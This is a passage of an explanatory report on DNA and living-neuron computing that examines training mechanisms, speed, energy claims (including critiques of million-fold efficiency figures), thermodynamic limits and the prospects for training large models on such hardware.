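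Suppose each example given to the four-pixel network releases 25 nanomolar of activator per dark pixel. One "row" example is clean, with pixels 1 and 2 dark, and the other is sloppy, with pixels 2 and 4 dark. Both "column" examples are clean, with pixels 1 and 3 dark.

| Weight after training (nanomolar) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Column | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

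A new image with pixels 1 and 2 dark now scores 75 for "row" and 50 for "column", so "row" wins.

In effect, the tube counts how often each pixel appears with each label, which is close to the averaging a computer did in 2018. Unlike a network trained on a GPU, it never corrects its errors, and its weights can only go up.

Caltech, where the work was done, says the system contains over a thousand types of strand and took seven years to develop. *A profile in courage*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 paper and its supplement, puts the number of strand types at about 1,200. According to the essay, the researchers abandoned their first design after three years because fixing any one of its seven problems made others worse. At one point, samples evaporated unevenly in their storage plates, which threw the concentrations far off.

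According to the essay, accuracy was between 53 and 81 per cent, depending on the digit. Cherry's thesis lists tests with the digit pairs 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 6 and 7. Guessing between two digits would be right half the time, so 53 per cent is close to chance. The network retained what it learned for at least several days, or for months if frozen.

Huang and Noh call the network retrainable but also say that such circuits are "use-once". The two descriptions are compatible. Cherry and Qian showed that the same set of molecules can learn different sets of patterns, so a fresh tube can learn a new task, but a tube that has classified an image cannot be reused.

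Learning from errors would need much more chemistry. In *Neural CRNs*, Nagipogu and Reif (2024) simulate reactions that calculate an output, compare it with the correct one, work out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjust the weights. These stages have to happen in order, so the design relies on a chemical clock to switch them on and off, and Nagipogu and Reif assume that such a clock exists. Any quantity that can be negative, such as an error, again needs two kinds of molecule.

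### Conditions in the tube

DNA circuits work in carefully prepared liquid. Cherry's experiments used a solution at pH 8 with 12.5 millimolar magnesium, whose positive ions let the negatively charged DNA strands come together despite repelling each other. Blood has less than a tenth as much magnesium and is slightly less alkaline. The circuits are usually run at around 25 °C. Jurinović and colleagues note that warmth generally speeds up displacement, but too much heat pulls the paired strands apart.

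The strands also have to be pure and present in the right proportions. Cherry heated them to 90 °C, cooled them slowly so that they paired up, separated the good complexes on a gel, then cut these out and soaked them for 24 hours to recover the DNA.

Even pure strands sometimes react when they shouldn't, which researchers call leak. The end of a double strand can open briefly, letting another strand in without a toehold. The strand that comes off looks exactly like a real signal. Designers can put strongly bound G–C pairs at the ends or add a few extra base pairs as clamps, but Jurinović and colleagues say some leak remains and the fixes usually make the system more complicated. Huang and Noh add that leak and unintended reactions between strands increase with more classes and longer patterns.

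Outside the laboratory, enzymes called nucleases could also damage a DNA network. They are common in blood and cells, where they cut up DNA. If the network stores its weights as DNA, they would destroy the weights along with the signals. Chemically modified DNA that resists these enzymes may help.

Finally, every run uses up fuel, weight complexes and annihilators. *Caltech's Heat rechargeable design powers nanoscale molecular machines* (2025) describes a partial solution by Tianqi Song and Qian. In their circuits, a third strand holds back one of two strands that would otherwise bind. An input frees the restrained strand, and the energy released drives the computation. Heating the tube and letting it cool resets the strands for the next input. Song and Qian used this method for both a logic circuit and a neural network. But the old input strands remain and would presumably build up in a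 closed tube, and a patient's body can't be heated this way.

Pei's group has used acidity, previously a nuisance, to control a DNA neural network. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron*, built switches from DNA that folds into a triple strand in acid, exposing a toehold. Different sequences fold at different levels of acidity. The network takes 64-pixel images. At pH 7, only some of its connections work, and it sorts the images into digits and letters. At pH 5, all 256 connections work, and it distinguishes 0, 9, A and Z. The researchers tested 20 images in the tube. The published accuracies of 89 per cent for two classes and 95 per cent for four come from the software model that supplied the weights.

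Xiong and colleagues suggest that such a network could respond to the acidity around tumours. Tumour tissue is usually only slightly acidic, at around pH 6.5 to 7, so the network would need switches that open at a higher pH. That looks feasible, since one version already works at pH 8. The network still needs purified strands and added magnesium, and it is no faster than its predecessors.

### Why trillions of molecules don't make it fast

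A reaction can't start until two molecules meet, and in these circuits that takes a long time. Cherry added each pixel strand of the 100-pixel images at 5 nanomolar. With the five-base toeholds used there, the rate constant should be roughly 10⁵ per molar per second, so a weight complex waits about

1/(10⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁹) = 2,000 seconds

or half an hour, for a pixel strand to react with it. Higher concentrations would shorten the wait, but Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling*, explain that researchers keep them low to limit unwanted reactions.

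A 200-microlitre sample at 100 nanomolar contains 12 trillion copies of a DNA strand, but in a neural network all of these copies together represent a single number. Leonard Adleman took better advantage of having many copies in 1994, when he used DNA to look for a route that visits every point on a map exactly once. The strands joined up at random into different routes, so a vast number of candidates could be tried at the same time, as Takiguchi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications*.

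A neural network does benefit from one kind of parallelism, because all the weights in a layer react at once. A layer with a hundred weights needn't take much longer than a layer with four. But each layer needs the totals from the one before it. At half an hour per layer, a network with 30 layers would take 15 hours to process one input, no matter how many molecules were in the tube. Cherry warns that extra layers could also cause errors, because the competing totals might be ready at different times.

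Zhu and colleagues timed several circuits at 25 °C and then sped them up by repeatedly freezing and thawing them. As the water freezes, ice squeezes the DNA into narrow channels of salty liquid, where strands meet much more often. Each cycle takes one minute in liquid nitrogen and five minutes in a warm bath.

| Circuit | Kinds of molecule, without inputs | Time at 25 °C | Time with freezing and thawing |
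|---|---|---|---|
| One OR gate | 7 | About 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| One AND gate | 7 | About 16 hours | 30 minutes |
| Two layers of gates | 13 | Over 10 hours | 36 minutes |
| Three layers of gates | 19 | Over 12 hours | 42 minutes |
| Network for eight digits | About 200 in total | About 36 hours | Under 20 minutes |

At 25 °C, every circuit took hours, though the times didn't rise consistently with the number of layers. Freezing and thawing made the digit network about 120 times faster, but it also increased leak somewhat in the single gates and can't be used for a circuit that has to work in a living body.

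These times give rough hourly classification rates. Cherry read the results of the nine-digit network after 24 hours or more, so one tube could classify at most 0.04 images an hour. A plate with 96 wells could classify four, or two if each image takes two wells, as it did in those experiments. With Zhu and colleagues' method, one tube could classify about three an hour, and 96 tubes frozen together could classify nearly 300, each with freshly prepared DNA. The nine-digit calculation consists of six weighted sums of 100 inputs, or about 1,200 operations. A processor doing a billion operations a second, which is slow by today's standards, could classify more than 800,000 images a second.

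### Samples that already contain the input

DNA circuits are better suited to testing blood than to classifying photographs, which would first have to be converted into DNA. A blood sample already contains molecules that carry information about disease, and a DNA circuit can react with some of them directly. The best candidates are microRNAs, short RNA molecules that help to control genes. Takiguchi and colleagues say that researchers have identified more than 2,000 microRNA sequences in the human genome, and that the levels of several often change together in diseases such as cancer. A circuit could combine a few of these levels into one answer, without a laboratory having to measure each separately. It also matters less here that DNA circuits are slow and can be used only once, because many medical tests already take hours and most test kits are single-use.

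Much of this work has so far used artificial samples. One circuit in Takiguchi and colleagues' review applies a decision tree to three microRNAs in synthetic samples made to resemble those of kidney cancer patients. Real samples contain far less microRNA than these circuits need. The digit networks run at up to 100 nanomolar, while useful tests must detect picomolar concentrations, which are thousands of times lower. A test would therefore have to amplify either the microRNA beforehand or the signal afterwards. Takiguchi and colleagues describe a simple two-input circuit with built-in amplification that can detect 30 femtomolar, about three million times less than 100 nanomolar.

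Huang and Noh propose training a network at the bedside on labelled patient samples. This would be an advantage over a circuit with fixed weights, but the sample would have to supply enough molecules for training, and its nucleases would break down the DNA that encodes the weights.

Working inside the body is harder still. Fischer (2026), in *Embedded DNA Inference in In-Body Nanonetworks*, simulates 50 tiny sensors along a millimetre of blood vessel, which release alarm molecules when they detect signs of disease. In one version, each sensor uses a small DNA circuit to combine signals from two disease markers before it releases the molecules. This improved detection when the signs were weak to moderate. When disease was present, a simple threshold on one marker often needed fewer alarm molecules and avoided the delay from the DNA reactions. The simulation covers only five minutes, and Fischer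 acknowledges that complex DNA circuits can take minutes or hours to approach their final answer.

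## How much energy could living or molecular hardware save?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and researchers and companies have cited that figure to suggest that living hardware could cut AI's energy use by a factor of a million or more. No machine has shown a saving that large. A CL1 draws about as much power as a whole brain but runs a culture with 430,000 times fewer neurons, and nearly all of that power keeps the cells alive. DNA reactions use very little energy per molecule, but a DNA neural network needs trillions of molecules to represent one number.

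### Where "1 million to 10 billion times" comes from

The largest estimate appeared in National Geographic. *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* (Agarwal, 2025) cites Johns Hopkins University research for the idea that biocomputing could cut AI's energy consumption by "1 million to 10 billion times". The source is almost certainly *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023), which contains both figures.

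The factor of a million comes from comparing the brain with Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2022, which performed 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second) on 21 megawatts. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that the brain performs about 1 exaflop on 20 watts. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same comparison. Feng Guo, who worked on the organoid that identified speakers, told Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times the brain's power.

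The factor of 10 billion combines the power advantage with a second advantage, learning from fewer examples. People can learn to judge whether two shapes are the same from about 10 examples, while 10 million were not enough for a neural network in 2018. Smirnova and colleagues call this a data advantage of more than a million and multiply it by the power advantage, also a million. However, a million times a million is 10¹², not 10¹⁰. Their result would fit honeybees, which need about 100 examples where a machine needs a million, a data advantage of 10,000.

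The multiplication also assumes that a person and a machine spend the same time on each example. A GPU can process thousands of small images in the time a person takes to look at one. A person who learns from ten examples has already spent years learning to see, whereas the network usually starts untrained.

Their other example gives a ratio far smaller than 10 billion. They estimate that training AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, took about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules, roughly what an adult's body uses in ten years. Ten years is also a reasonable guess at how long a top player trains. The player's brain alone would use about 6 × 10⁹ joules in that time, so AlphaGo used about six times as much, although the player also learns many other things in those years.

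Smirnova and colleagues say that their comparisons only illustrate the brain's efficiency. They also warn that an organoid computer would have very different power needs from a human body, because cell culture takes so much energy relative to a small organoid.

FinalSpark claimed that its own bioprocessors use a million times less power than digital processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *World's first bioprocessor uses 16 human brain organoids*. A brain uses about 0.23 nanowatts per neuron, so 16 organoids of 10,000 neurons each would use about 37 microwatts. But *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also needs two incubators, pumps, amplifiers, cameras and computers. One desktop computer drawing 50 watts would use more than a million times as much power as the organoids.

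Jordan and colleagues also estimate that generating 100 billion words a day with a 65-billion-parameter language model takes 450 to 600 billion joules, or 4.5 to 6 joules per word. A person who writes 40 words a minute takes 1.5 seconds per word, and a 20-watt brain uses 30 joules in that time. By these figures, the brain has no energy advantage on this task, let alone a million-fold one, although it is doing much else at the same time and the estimate leaves out the energy used to train the model.

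### How many operations does a brain perform?

Nobody has measured the brain's FLOPs, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. According to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, expressing a nervous system's speed in FLOPS is at best difficult and at worst a mismeasurement. The brain's power consumption is also uncertain. That article puts it at 12 watts, while Zhou and colleagues give a range of 10 to 20 watts.

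One way to estimate the brain's computing rate is to count synaptic events, meaning spikes arriving at synapses. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* assumes 2,000 connections per neuron and 4 spikes a second, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ events a second for 86 billion neurons. If each event counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, the brain performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 1/700 of an exaflop. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, also judged that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

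The choice of computer also matters, because Frontier's score is for 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks don't need. The table shows how many times as much power as a 20-watt brain each machine would use at full speed, assuming NVIDIA's Rubin GPU draws about 2,000 watts.

| Machine | Operations per second per watt | Power ratio if the brain does 10¹⁸ a second | Power ratio if the brain does 10¹⁵ a second |
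|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 64-bit | 52 billion | 950,000 | 950 |
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 trillion | 36,000 | 36 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 25 trillion | 2,000 | 2 |

The "million-fold" advantage could therefore be as small as a factor of two. The lower ratios favor GPUs because they are based on full speed, which GPUs rarely reach when serving a single user. These ratios also treat a synapse as doing no more than a multiply-and-add. If synapses or the branches of neurons do more than that, the brain's advantage is larger, but neuroscientists disagree about how much more they do.

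Computers that simulate neurons in detail look much less efficient. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reports 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event for a simulated patch of cortex on SpiNNaker, and almost the same for an ordinary computing cluster. The brain uses roughly 30 femtojoules per event, about 200 million times less. But other networks on SpiNNaker needed only about 20 nanojoules per event, so the figure depends heavily on the network. According to *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure*, the brain is about 10,000 times as efficient as an analogue neuromorphic chip, and a modern manufacturing process might narrow that gap by a factor of 50.

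Simulating a brain is a poor test of how much energy a computer needs to do a brain's job, because the computer has to copy how neurons work. Giving a person a computer's job is an equally unfair test. A person's brain uses about 600 joules during a long division that takes 30 seconds, while one operation on an A100 uses less than a trillionth of a joule. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs made the same point to Scientific American, conceding that a pocket calculator would always beat him at long division.

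### The calculator and the 6,000-watt GPU

Cortical Labs' founder, Hon Weng Chong, also said that each CL1 uses less power than a handheld calculator, according to NDTV's *Startup Builds Data Centres Powered By Human Brain Cells, Not Chips*, which carries the same text as Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026). But the CL1 draws more than 20,000 times as much power as a simple calculator, which runs on well under a milliwatt and so needs only a small solar cell.

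The statement could be true if it counts only the energy the cells use. If each neuron uses as much power as one in the brain, 200,000 neurons use about 47 microwatts, or two millionths of what the machine draws. The rest goes to electronics and life support. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* lists pumps, gas mixing, temperature control and filtration as parts of the life support.

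The best evidence on the whole machine's power use comes from the company's own measurements. Zhou and colleagues collected 96,186 readings from 67 CL1s over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, with nine out of ten readings between 17.5 and 25.2 watts. They compare this with 579 to 641 watts for a workstation with a GPU, but say a fair efficiency comparison isn't possible yet because nobody knows how to measure how much computation a culture does.

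The company's publicity used a much larger number for the GPU. A press release reprinted in Electronics Online's *Cortical Labs launches biological data centre in Melbourne* (2026) compares 30 watts for a CL1 with "up to 6000 W" for a single GPU. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 6,000 watts is closer to the power draw of a server with eight of them. The figure could also be a typing error, since BroBible's *Biotech Company Building The First AI Data Centers* gives 600 watts in the same comparison.

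Rack figures have also caused confusion. The partners in a Singapore project switched on a rack of 20 CL1s in August 2026. Cortical Labs says the full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts and each unit about 25, so the 20 units use about 500 watts and shared equipment presumably uses the rest. Including shared equipment, the rack uses 40 to 50 watts per CL1. The Next Web first reported 850 to 1,000 watts per unit, as Data Center Dynamics had, but later corrected its report.

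Either way, the rack uses very little power for a data centre, where a dense AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts. But low power saves energy only if the machine does useful work. In March 2026, Cortical Labs said it would compare the CL1's efficiency with that of conventional systems over the following months. The Next Web found no benchmark or figure for work done per watt in the August announcement. Chong told Information Age, in *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*, that biocomputing isn't meant to replace silicon, and pointed to drones and robots as better uses.

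### The energy cost of one move

The energy used in the grid-world experiment by Zhou and colleagues can be compared directly with that of software, because software can play the same game. At 22.7 watts, a move that takes 6 to 12 seconds, including feedback, uses 136 to 272 joules.

The rival program in the experiment had eight hidden neurons. With one input for the smell and three outputs for the actions, such a network has 32 weights, so each decision takes about 64 FLOPs. A microcontroller drawing 50 milliwatts could make that decision in less than a tenth of a millisecond, using under 5 microjoules. The CL1 uses at least 27 million times as much energy per decision as the microcontroller would.

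Even without the life support, the cells would use 0.3 to 0.6 millijoules per move, still at least 50 times as much as the microcontroller. Leaving out the feedback, which a fully trained culture might not need, would cut the time by only two thirds.

Learning from fewer moves doesn't save energy here either. A culture's 150 moves use 20,000 to 41,000 joules. If the software plays 1,000 episodes of 30 moves, and each training step takes four times as long as a decision, the microcontroller would still use less than a joule in total.

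The grid world is a very easy task, which favors small programs. On harder tasks, the microcontroller's energy use would rise with the size of the network, while the CL1 would still draw about 23 watts. A culture would compare better on a harder task done in the same few seconds, but the task would have to be very much harder. By Verma's measurements, an H100 serving 64 requests can write at least 1,500 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter language model on the energy the CL1 uses for one move in the grid world.

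### A brain's worth of CL1s

Scaling up the CL1 shows how much of the brain's efficiency gets lost in the equipment. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The number of CL1s needed to hold that many depends on which neuron count is right:

| Neurons per CL1 | Units needed | Power at 22.7 watts each | Power at 40–50 watts each, as in a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 107,500 | 2.4 megawatts | 4.3–5.4 megawatts |
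| 200,000 | 430,000 | 9.8 megawatts | 17–22 megawatts |

At 200,000 neurons per unit and rack-level power, the total power draw is about the same as Frontier's 21 megawatts, so the million-fold advantage disappears. The cultures also wouldn't form a brain, because they would be flat, immature and mostly unconnected to one another.

Future machines could use far less power per neuron. Most of the power goes to running the box, and a box with ten times as many cells needn't draw ten times as much. Smirnova and colleagues aim for organoids of about 10 million cells. If a unit could support one of those on the same 22.7 watts, a brain's worth of neurons would need 8,600 units and about 195 kilowatts. Many cultures could also share one heater and one set of pumps. Overhead can be much lower than it is now, since the human body uses about 100 watts, five times as much as its 20-watt brain, while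 the CL1 draws almost 500,000 times as much as its cells.

The game's pace could also change, because Zhou and colleagues chose how long each step lasted. The CL1's electronics can respond in a fraction of a millisecond. If a culture needed only a tenth of a second per move, the machine's energy use would fall to about 2 joules.

The 22.7-watt figure, however, leaves out some of what it takes to grow and maintain the cells. The cultures in that experiment matured on the chips for 60 days, with fresh medium three times a week. Staff then changed the medium by hand every day for most of the groups. Someone also has to manufacture the medium, and Chong told Information Age that the tubing needs replacing every five to six months. Thicker tissue also needs a way to get oxygen and nutrients to cells far from the surface, which blood vessels do in a real brain.

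### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Physics sets a lower limit on the energy of ordinary computation on any hardware. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat.

The argument uses a box containing a single gas molecule. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means making it 0 without knowing what it was before. Removing the partition between the halves lets the molecule move through the whole volume *V*. A piston then moves in slowly from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

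One molecule at temperature *T* in a volume *v* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*v*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The work done by the piston is the pressure added up over the change in volume:

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v*, from *V*/2 to *V*, = *kT* ln 2

The molecule's temperature hasn't changed, so it has the same energy at the end as at the beginning. All the work must leave the box as heat. At 27 °C (300 kelvin), this heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

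Cooling the computer lowers the minimum but doesn't save energy overall. Even a perfect refrigerator needs enough power to cancel the gain exactly.

| Event | Joules | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 27 °C | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Joining two DNA strands (Adleman's estimate) | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 17 |
| One synaptic event in the brain | 5–40 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2–14 million |
| One 4-bit operation on a Rubin GPU | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 14 million |
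| One operation on an A100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 240 million |
| Fetching one bit from an A100's memory | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.6 billion |

The estimated energy per synaptic event comes from dividing 20 watts by the number of events per second, again assuming that neurons fire 4 times a second. The estimate is a range because Smirnova and colleagues give both 125 trillion synapses and more than 10¹⁵ connections, and the result depends on which is right. If neurons fire less often, each event uses more energy.

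The table's rows don't describe equal amounts of work. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand logic gates, so a GPU is closer to the limit than it appears in the table, perhaps by a factor of a thousand.

DNA has by far the lowest energy use per operation, but its figure is the least useful of all because it counts a single molecular reaction as an operation. Leonard Adleman calculated in 1994 that one joule could drive 2 × 10¹⁹ joining reactions, each between two molecules. In a DNA neural network, 12 trillion copies of a strand can represent one number. If every copy reacts and each reaction uses as much energy as Adleman calculated, together they use 0.6 microjoules, more than 800,000 times as much as one operation on an A100.

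Laboratory work adds much more energy use. Heating a 200-microlitre sample from 25 to 90 °C, the temperature that Cherry used to prepare DNA complexes, takes about 54 joules. The nine-digit network does about 1,200 operations per image, so if every sample needed its own heating, that would be 45 millijoules per operation. One batch can supply many samples, but even if it supplied a million, the DNA would still use far more energy per operation than the GPU. This would matter a great deal in a data centre, though it hardly matters in a single-use medical test.

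### Why real machines use more

A piston moving infinitely slowly in a perfect box can reach Landauer's minimum, but real hardware needs more energy because it has to be reliable, finish in a reasonable time and send its results somewhere.

**Reliability.** An energy barrier helps keep heat from flipping a stored bit. The chance that a random jolt gets over a barrier of height *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). For one error in 10¹⁵ tries, *E* has to be about 35*kT*, or 50 times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. A machine could in principle recover the energy it spends on raising the barrier, but ordinary transistors turn that energy into heat each time they switch.

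**Speed.** A fast push on the piston heats the gas, so the gas pushes back harder. Similarly, suddenly charging a wire with capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* wastes *CV*²/2 in the wire's resistance *R*. Raising the voltage gradually over a time *t* much longer than *RC* wastes only about *CV*² × *RC*/*t*. Taking ten times longer wastes a tenth as much energy, but the chip then needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time.

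Moving one bit along a millimetre of wire on a chip wastes about 64 femtojoules, 22 million times Landauer's minimum, because the wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads and has to be charged to 0.8 volts. This is why NorthPole gains so much by keeping memory beside its arithmetic circuits. The brain also uses energy to move signals. Smirnova and colleagues count around 850,000 kilometres of nerve fibres in it.

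Reversible computing is meant to use less energy than Landauer's minimum by never erasing information. A computer that can run every step backwards doesn't have to release the heat that erasing information would. According to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, this works in principle but is unlikely to work at the speeds that ordinary processors need.

### Is the brain already near its limit?

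A synaptic event uses millions of times Landauer's minimum energy, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain is instead close to the efficiency limit for any practical machine.

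Cannell's main objection is that erasing a bit is the wrong comparison, because a synapse does an analogue multiply-and-add, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch. A signal made of *n* ions or molecules varies randomly by about √*n*, so telling 100 levels apart takes around 10,000 of them. If moving each one reliably takes 50 times Landauer's minimum, the total is roughly 1.4 femtojoules. The brain's 5 to 40 femtojoules is then only 4 to 30 times the limit, before counting the energy for sending signals along nerve fibres, which Cannell thinks dominates.

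The result depends strongly on the precision. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that each synapse stores 4.7 bits, or about 26 levels. Telling 26 levels apart takes only about 700 ions, which lowers the limit to 0.1 femtojoules and puts the brain's energy use 50 to 400 times above it. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection in the debate that followed, asking why a synapse should need to move thousands of molecules and ions at all.

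*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes his physics, including the factor of 50 for reliability. The objection has merit, because reliability requires a high energy barrier but the energy that raises it needn't become heat. Cannell answers that several analyses, including Landauer's own, support a higher energy requirement for reliable erasure. Both sides have a point, since Cannell's figure describes switches like those engineers build, while the critic's describes what physics permits. The dispute went on long enough that another forum member offered prizes for checking the claims, as *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* recounts.

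Other readers accepted that the brain is efficient but doubted that we can infer much about machines from this. Evolution had to build the brain from proteins and salty water, cool it with blood, and fit it into a skull. An engineer can use metal wires, light and a large cooling system, so the best possible design under the brain's constraints can be mediocre under an engineer's.

Cannell's claim that the brain sits at a fundamental physical limit is therefore not well supported, but the brain does seem to be very efficient for a machine made of cells. The GPU figures also fit this weaker claim. A four-bit operation on Rubin takes about as much energy as a synaptic event, so silicon already matches the brain on arithmetic, and most of the remaining gap is the energy used to move data.

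Cannell took up the question because it affects how fast AI might improve. If the brain is near the limit, an AI that matched its efficiency could improve its own hardware only a little, making a sudden leap in ability less likely. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted this, arguing that the first step is to find algorithms as capable as the brain's, and that these could arrive on hardware much less efficient than a brain.

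## Could large AI models be trained or run on such hardware?

No biological or neuromorphic hardware can train a large AI model today, and training will probably stay on GPUs and similar chips for many years. Neuromorphic silicon can already run a finished model. Training is harder because it needs error signals that travel back through every layer, weights precise enough to record tiny changes, fast links between chips, and thousands of identical copies that share their updates.

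### What training requires

Large networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. Take two neurons in a row, with an input of 1, a first weight of 0.5 and a second weight of 2. The first neuron outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1. If the right answer was 1.5, the output is 0.5 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the corrections are:

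- second weight: 0.1 × 0.5 (the error) × 0.5 (the first neuron's output) = 0.025
- first weight: 0.1 × 0.5 (the error) × 2 (the second weight) × 1 (the input) = 0.1

The output rises to 0.6 × 2.025, or about 1.2. The correction to the first weight depends on the second weight, which determines how strongly the first neuron affects the output. In a chain of 30 neurons, correcting the first weight requires knowing the other 29. If a computer's record of each of those 29 weights were 10 per cent too high, the correction would be almost 16 times too large. Random errors would partly cancel, but an analogue device whose weights are poorly known is still hard to train this way.

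Most corrections are also tiny. A memristor with 64 levels can't change by less than about 1.6 per cent of its range, so smaller corrections are lost unless a digital computer keeps a running total of them.

Developers train large models in many copies because training takes so much computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 40,000 years to do this, while 100,000 of them would need about five months. To divide the work, developers load the same model onto many groups of chips and give each group different data. The groups then average their weight changes and continue from the same new weights, which only works if a given weight has the same function in every copy.

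### How the substrates measure up

| Substrate | Sending errors back | Precise weights | Fast links | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living neurons | No known method | Nobody can set them directly, and they drift | About 60 electrodes per CL1 | No |
| Neuromorphic silicon | Possible in principle, but NorthPole only does inference | Digital, often with few bits | Yes | Yes |
| Memristors | Possible by running the grid in reverse | Usually 2–6 bits, about 13 at best | Yes, through converters | Only approximate |
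| DNA reactions | Only in simulation | Set by concentration | No | Yes, by dividing a tube |

Memristor grids meet the first requirement better than their analogue nature suggests. Engineers can apply the errors to the columns as voltages and read the currents from the rows. In the 2 by 2 grid from the discussion of molecular memristors, errors of 0.1 and 0.2 volts would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7 milliamps on row 1 and 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 milliamps on row 2. Backpropagation needs these sums, and the grid computes them with its actual weights rather than a computer's record of them. However, the memristors must conduct equally well in both directions, and other circuits must store each layer's outputs and update the weights. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (2026) also cites work on backpropagation inside networks made of light or of mechanical parts.

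Most physical systems offer no such shortcut. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) describes the usual workaround, in which a computer simulates the device and calculates the corrections from the simulation. Small differences between the simulation and the device can add up over many layers and make training unstable. The simulation also has to grow with the device, so the digital computer limits the size of the network. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) instead proposes giving each part of the device its own training goal, so that no error has to travel back through the layers. Nobody has yet trained a large language model this way.

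Living cultures have the most serious problem. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) points out that they lack any directly accessible equivalent of this kind of training.

A trained DNA network is easy to copy. Dividing its tube into ten gives ten networks with the same concentrations, and therefore the same weights. Mixing two tubes trained on different examples should average their weights. But each layer takes half an hour to compute, which rules out training on billions of examples.

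### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and helped to popularise backpropagation, uses the term "mortal computation" for learning that exploits the quirks of one device. His abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) starts from the fact that digital computers keep software separate from hardware. Every chip has to run a program identically, which requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. A machine that learns could instead use cheap, low-power analogue parts, each slightly different.

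For example, a memristor might conduct 20 per cent more than its setting. If the desired weight is 0.5, training on the device itself would compensate by lowering the setting to about 0.42, even if nobody knew about the fault. But copying that setting to a memristor that conducts 20 per cent too little would give a weight of about 0.33.

The settings are therefore useful only on the device that learned them, and when it breaks, what it learned is lost. A new device can learn by imitating the old one's outputs, a method called distillation, but Hinton considers this slow and painful.

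Hinton doesn't recommend mortal computation for building the most capable AI. In a panel published by MIT's CBMM (2023), he recalled considering analogue hardware as a way to save energy and concluding that digital intelligence is probably better. On this view, evolution couldn't produce digital intelligence because it needs too much energy.

### Copies against teachers

Hinton's case rests largely on how fast copies of a model can share what they learn. In a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits when they average their weights. People have to use language, and the blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) reports Hinton's estimate that a sentence carries about 100 bits. One exchange between copies therefore carries as much information as about 10 billion sentences, which would take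 about 1,600 years to say at five seconds each.

However, a copy has learned much less than the trillion bits it sends. If each copy reads a million words between exchanges, and each word carries about 10 bits of information, then its weight changes can contain at most about 10 million bits of information about the text. This reduces the advantage over a sentence from a factor of 10 billion to 100,000. That is still very large, and it grows with the number of copies, since each one benefits from everything the others have read.

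The limit of 100 bits per sentence applies to human teachers, but machines can send data directly to each other. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. With 100,000 possible tokens and 16 bits for each probability, a student model could receive 1.6 million bits per token. Most of those probabilities are close to zero and teach it little, but the student still learns much more than it would from the chosen token alone.

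A mortal device can also learn from a digital model. *Noisy Machines* (2020) used distillation to transfer knowledge from a clean digital network to a noisy version of the kind that would run on analogue hardware. If the hardware failed, the digital teacher would still exist and could train a replacement. This weakens Hinton's argument about running models but leaves his argument about training them mostly intact, because the teacher was trained on digital chips. Devices with different quirks might also each need separate training, whereas GPUs can all load the same file.

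### Moving a readout to another culture

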